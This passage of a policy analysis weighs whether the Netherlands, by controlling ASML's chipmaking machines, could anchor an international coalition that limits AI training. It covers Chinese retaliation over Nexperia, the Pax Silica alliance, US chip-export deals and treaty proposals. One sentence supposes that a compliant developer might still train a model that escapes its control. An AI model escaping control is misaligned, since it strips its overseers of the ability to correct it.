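The United States would try to stop the Netherlands and its partners from acting together. Casteels notes that it prefers to deal with European governments one at a time, which is easy because each issues its own export licences. It could, for example, offer Germany tariff relief while threatening the Dutch. European governments also have less interest in limiting AI than a safety coalition would need. Reiners observes that the EU benefits when Chinese developers compete with closed American models, and a strict training limit would restrain both.

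### Nexperia and the risk from China

The Netherlands has recently faced Chinese retaliation. Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes simple parts, such as transistors and diodes, that often cost a few cents each. In late September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take powers over the company's decisions, saying it feared that technology and production might leave Europe.

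American pressure was part of the reason, according to CSIS. Washington had just announced that its restrictions on listed Chinese companies would also apply to firms in which they owned at least half the shares, which would have included Nexperia. (It later postponed the rule.)

China responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages most of the company's chips. Carmakers had not thought of these parts as scarce, and they could not switch quickly to others because they must test a new component before using it. Honda had to stop production at plants in Mexico. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, about seven weeks after issuing it.

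The comparison with ASML is imperfect, since Nexperia's plant was in China and the Dutch government had taken powers over a Chinese-owned company. But the case shows how fast a larger country can respond, and how much of the damage can fall on companies with no part in the dispute. It also suggests that seven weeks of disruption may be enough to change Dutch policy, while a halt to EUV deliveries would have hardly any effect on chip production in that time.

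Reiners expects Beijing to punish the Netherlands as a warning to other countries if the MATCH Act forces ASML to stop servicing machines in China. China could restrict rare earth exports again, and since April 2026 its regulations have combined its export controls and anti-sanctions laws into a single system. ASML also has more revenue to lose in China, which provided 27% of its total in 2025, than in the United States, which provided about 16%.

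Whether a safety condition would provoke China depends on which machines it covered. Beijing might welcome one that applied only to EUV, because Chinese companies can't buy those machines and the condition would restrain their American competitors. But Washington would then call the policy a gift to China. Extending the condition to immersion DUV machines would be fairer and would reach Chinese developers, but both superpowers might then retaliate against the Netherlands at once.

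### The seizure of ASML in "Europe 2031"

*Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States might threaten Europe if Europe fell much further behind in AI. In this scenario, by 2030 the leading American AI company is buying struggling European carmakers and toolmakers for their factories and data. A year later, the US vice president phones the Dutch, French and German leaders and tells them to hand over control of ASML or lose access to American computing power, according to The Parliament Magazine.

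The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence that Washington would try to seize ASML or that Europe would give in. In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike shares the writers' sense of urgency and their frustration with EU policy. But the title is a fair warning about how to read the scenario, which leaves Europe to choose between becoming an American protectorate, turning to China and fading into irrelevance.

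The story also treats ASML purely as a weakness. Both superpowers badly need its machines in 2031, but that need gives the three leaders no useful threat of their own because the story makes Europe so dependent by then.

A government could prepare for that kind of threat before it announced a safety condition. If Europe had enough computing capacity to keep essential services running for a year, the vice president's call would be far less frightening. That capacity would not have to match the best American data centres. The Dutch government could also ask ASML and Trumpf to develop a light source without American parts, though this would take many years and the US government would notice.

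## Would a coalition that includes the United States do better?

A coalition that included the United States would be much harder to break up than one that had to resist it. But it would probably not limit what American developers could train, because the US government would have the most power to enforce a limit and also the most to lose from it. A coalition of this kind already exists, and it does not make access conditional on safety commitments.

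### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a group of states, led by the US State Department, that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) lists seven founding signatories in December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By August 2026 there were 25.

The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June 2026. The EU signed the same month, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Bits&Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* reports that the Dutch had signalled early on that they would join but waited until the EU was on board. They preferred to move with their neighbours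 even though the declaration required very little of them.

Pax Silica's members control most of the inputs that a safety coalition would need. The Netherlands makes EUV machines, Japan makes photoresist, South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory, and the United States makes the light sources and much of the other fab equipment. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) lists Germany, which makes the mirrors, as a member. Taiwan has expressed support. The main gap is in gallium and heavy rare earths, which China controls.

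Pax Silica's purpose is commercial and strategic. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes it as a coalition of trusted partners that would compete with China on AI supply chains. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs it, told the Financial Times that no other grouping was "purpose-built to manage the AI economy" (Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026)).

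Bean supports Pax Silica but finds, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, that it has produced few tangible results so far. One of its more concrete projects is a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama, for which the State Department has offered up to $50 million, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The system would verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to pick out risky ones. Bean thinks the data could help enforce export controls on chips and minerals. A safety coalition could use the same data to find chips missing from its registry.

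### Does the declaration mention safety?

The *Pax Silica Declaration* contains no AI safety commitment. Its closest statement is that "trustworthy systems are essential" to the members' security and prosperity, but it doesn't define trustworthy or place any duty on developers. It also supports cooperation to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control", which concerns who gets the technology and sets no limits on what they may build with it. The version in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* refers more sharply to "countries or entities of concern", but it contains no safety condition either.

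The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new chip policy. Later documents mostly favour faster development. In June 2026, 35 countries signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which calls for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and wider access to computing power. Helberg said at the signing that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

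On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration. It proposes working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates no trade bans or treaty-like obligations. Neither the Netherlands nor the EU signed it.

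Members could add a sentence about safety to any of these texts, but it would not be binding. To make it binding, they would have to choose a commitment, find inspectors, and each write the condition into their own export licences. The working group on technology security would be a natural place to start, although it does not include the Netherlands, where EUV machines are made.

Export licences would still not cover the developers that matter most. An American company that buys chips from an American supplier for a data centre in Texas isn't exporting anything, so Congress or a federal agency would have to impose the safety condition separately. Taiwan could in principle impose it on TSMC's chip exports, but its government relies on American protection and would be very unlikely to do so against Washington's wishes.

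### What Washington has asked of chip buyers

The United States has often attached conditions to exports. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a programme from 2007 that let approved companies, at first in China, receive certain dual-use goods without individual licences. In return, the companies accepted monitoring and made promises about how they would use the goods.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 applied this approach to the whole world. It let companies in 18 close allies buy advanced chips with few restrictions and kept the chips from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Most other countries faced a national cap equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s through 2027. A government could double its cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States, and companies could get more chips by meeting security standards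 at their data centres. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in May 2025, two days before most of it was due to take effect.

The caps would have limited AI development only very loosely. With 50,000 H100s running at half their rated speed, a developer could pass MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations in about eleven hours. The rule was meant to keep most frontier training in the United States and allied countries, where it could continue at any scale.

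In the Gulf, the United States replaced general caps on chip exports with negotiated deals. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to prevent chips from being diverted, as part of a plan for a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

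The Emirates have since gone further and proposed a system that would give verifiable information about the location, control and authorised use of American AI chips, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Inspectors enforcing a training limit would want much the same information, so the governments involved would only have to change what counts as authorised.

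Washington has restricted some chip sales to China and allowed others. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD sell two weaker chips there in return for 15% of the revenue, as Gomes recounts. In December it authorised sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Elcano Royal Institute interprets this as a "moving gap" policy, in which older chips go to China, the income helps pay for the next generation, and China stays six to 18 months behind. Current rules also include the data-centre licences and checks on remote users that the Commerce Department introduced in 2026.

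These terms govern who may use American technology, where, and how well they must guard it, but they don't limit how capable or dangerous a model may be. G42 could meet its security requirements and still train a model that escaped its control. Some of these measures would still be useful for safety. A registry for finding smuggled chips also helps to find undeclared training runs, and a developer must be able to protect its model from theft to keep a promise about how people use it.

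Washington's June 2026 order against foreign use of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models came closer to a safety measure. Anthropic said officials were worried that outsiders might compromise or obtain the models, The National reports. Helberg said that his government views danger "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security". The order restricted who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from training stronger ones. Still, Helberg's remark suggests that US officials would be more receptive to a condition about cyberattacks than to one about superintelligence.

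### Proposals that rely on American power

Belfield would build on the export controls that the United States and its allies already have. Under the proposed Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries with certified rules for frontier developers could import advanced AI chips in large quantities, so countries would have an incentive to adopt such rules to keep their access. Buyers could stockpile gallium to withstand a refusal, but stockpiled chips become outdated within a few years.

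The agreement would develop in four steps. Members would first register every advanced chip, which could take reports from as few as six companies. They would then record who is responsible for each chip and audit a random sample, and later require security features in the chips. They would refuse to supply chips to countries outside the system only in the last step. Belfield expects members to be willing to do this because no regulated country wants a neighbour to become a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven. The burden on other industries would be small, since fewer than one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip.

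The plan's weakest assumption is that the United States would regulate its own developers. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, an executive order by President Biden required companies to report their largest training runs and share safety-test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The United States could now fail the certification test, in which case the other members would have to stop sending it chips.

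Gomes proposes building the condition into the hardware. Manufacturers would fit AI chips with tamper-resistant modules, and in return governments would let them sell to more countries. The modules would keep a signed record of every training run above a set size and restrict the most capable models to approved machines. They would also report regularly to a licensing authority, and a chip whose module missed a report would lose some of its functions. Buyers in any country would receive the condition with the chip, without a chain of flow-down clauses.

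Gomes's starting rules only make large training runs visible, though a later version could add a limit. But the proposal depends on buyers trusting a chip that a foreign authority can slow down, and China has shown little such trust. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown functions in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. The promise of new export markets also gives manufacturers no reason to put the modules in chips they sell at home.

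Under a third plan, the United States would control the scarce good, which would be frontier models. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, draws on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment and considers offering countries assured access to American models in exchange for safety and security commitments. Even a country that can do most things with cheap models may want the best ones for a few purposes.

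According to the memo itself, many governments probably would not trust the offer. The United States had just cut off foreign users, and the reaction abroad was mostly about its power to do so, not what the models could do. Many governments also care more about jobs and dependence than about catastrophic risk, and some have little that the United States wants in return. Even if the bargain worked, it would mostly bind countries that train no frontier models.

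*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the only one of these proposals designed to stop both American and Chinese developers. An executive council led by the two countries would run its training limits and could admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", so the Netherlands might get a seat. The coalition would also restrict exports of AI chips and chip inputs. Restricting ASML's machines would then help enforce a limit that both superpowers had already accepted, which is much easier than forcing a limit on either of them.

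Each superpower would join mainly for assurance that the other has stopped. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Other countries would join to gain security guarantees and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes, or to avoid sanctions. The plan is weakest politically, because it would give up the American lead and, as its proponents concede, the will to adopt it does not yet exist.

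| Proposal | Who accepts the condition | What they get | Would it bind American developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Countries that import advanced chips | Continued supply | Only if Washington regulates them |
| Safety-conditioned exports (Gomes) | Chipmakers and foreign buyers | More markets, more chips | Only if chips sold at home carry the modules |
| Assured access (Stanford) | Countries that want American models | Reliable access | No |
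| US-China agreement (MIRI) | Both superpowers, then other countries | Assurance that rivals have stopped | Yes |

### What American membership would change

If the United States were a member, the Dutch could withhold machines without fearing American tariffs, financial sanctions or the loss of American military support. The coalition could also use the foreign direct product rule to reach fabs and data centres that Dutch and Japanese law can't. Members would also find it harder to leave. If the Netherlands began supplying buyers the coalition had refused, the United States could withhold the light sources for Dutch machines.

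In the repeated game from the discussion of defection, a penalty of 5 a year was enough to keep a reasonably patient member from cheating. The United States could impose a penalty of that size on almost any ally, but no ally could do the same to the United States. If Washington stopped enforcing the condition against OpenAI or Google, the other members could either accept this or withhold machines from the fabs that supply those companies. If they withheld the machines, they would face the American retaliation they had hoped to avoid by inviting the United States in.

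American companies would press for exemptions from the start. The Elcano Royal Institute calls the H200 decision a concession to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and thinks large technology firms are unlikely to give up markets. If Washington will loosen controls on its main rival to help one company's sales, it will probably struggle to maintain a training limit that the whole industry opposes.

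Members could make it harder for the United States to leave by sharing control of the chips. Gomes describes a design in which a quorum of states would set the rules the hardware enforces, so no government could relax them alone. The design would work only for chips made after everyone agreed to it, and the United States would have to give up a power it now holds alone.

An American president who refused to restrain American AI developers for the sake of the Dutch might do so in return for a verified limit on Chinese developers. But Beijing has good reason to see any American-led chip coalition as an attempt to contain China. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment.

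Belfield replies that the Secure Chips Agreement would treat China better than the current controls do, because China could regain access to chips by proving that it met the safety rules. That is a fair point about the design, but China would still have to believe that Washington would honour the certificate. The United States abandoned the Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it, and cut partner governments off from Mythos within two weeks of their getting access.

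An American-led coalition without China could probably agree to track chips and test whether new models can carry out serious cyberattacks. Washington already worries about both smuggling and hacking, so it would give up little. For the same reason, this would be the kind of shallow agreement that Barrett and Nordhaus expect to survive. It could catch some dangerous models before release, but it would not slow the training of larger models.

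### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Some employees of frontier AI companies have called for something stronger. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They argued that no company or country could safely slow down alone.

The American government's own initiative had different aims. None of the five working groups in the San Francisco Declaration is about limiting or slowing AI, and two are about innovation and adoption.

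The Chinese response was about exclusion. On 25 November the state-run newspaper Science and Technology Daily published *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary that accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. China has also been trying to build its own institutions for AI governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. China's calls for cooperation leave room for talks, but cooperation could mean more chips for China as easily as fewer large training runs for everyone. The two sides were arguing over who gets access to the supply chain, while a safety coalition would need them to agree on limits to its use that apply to everyone.
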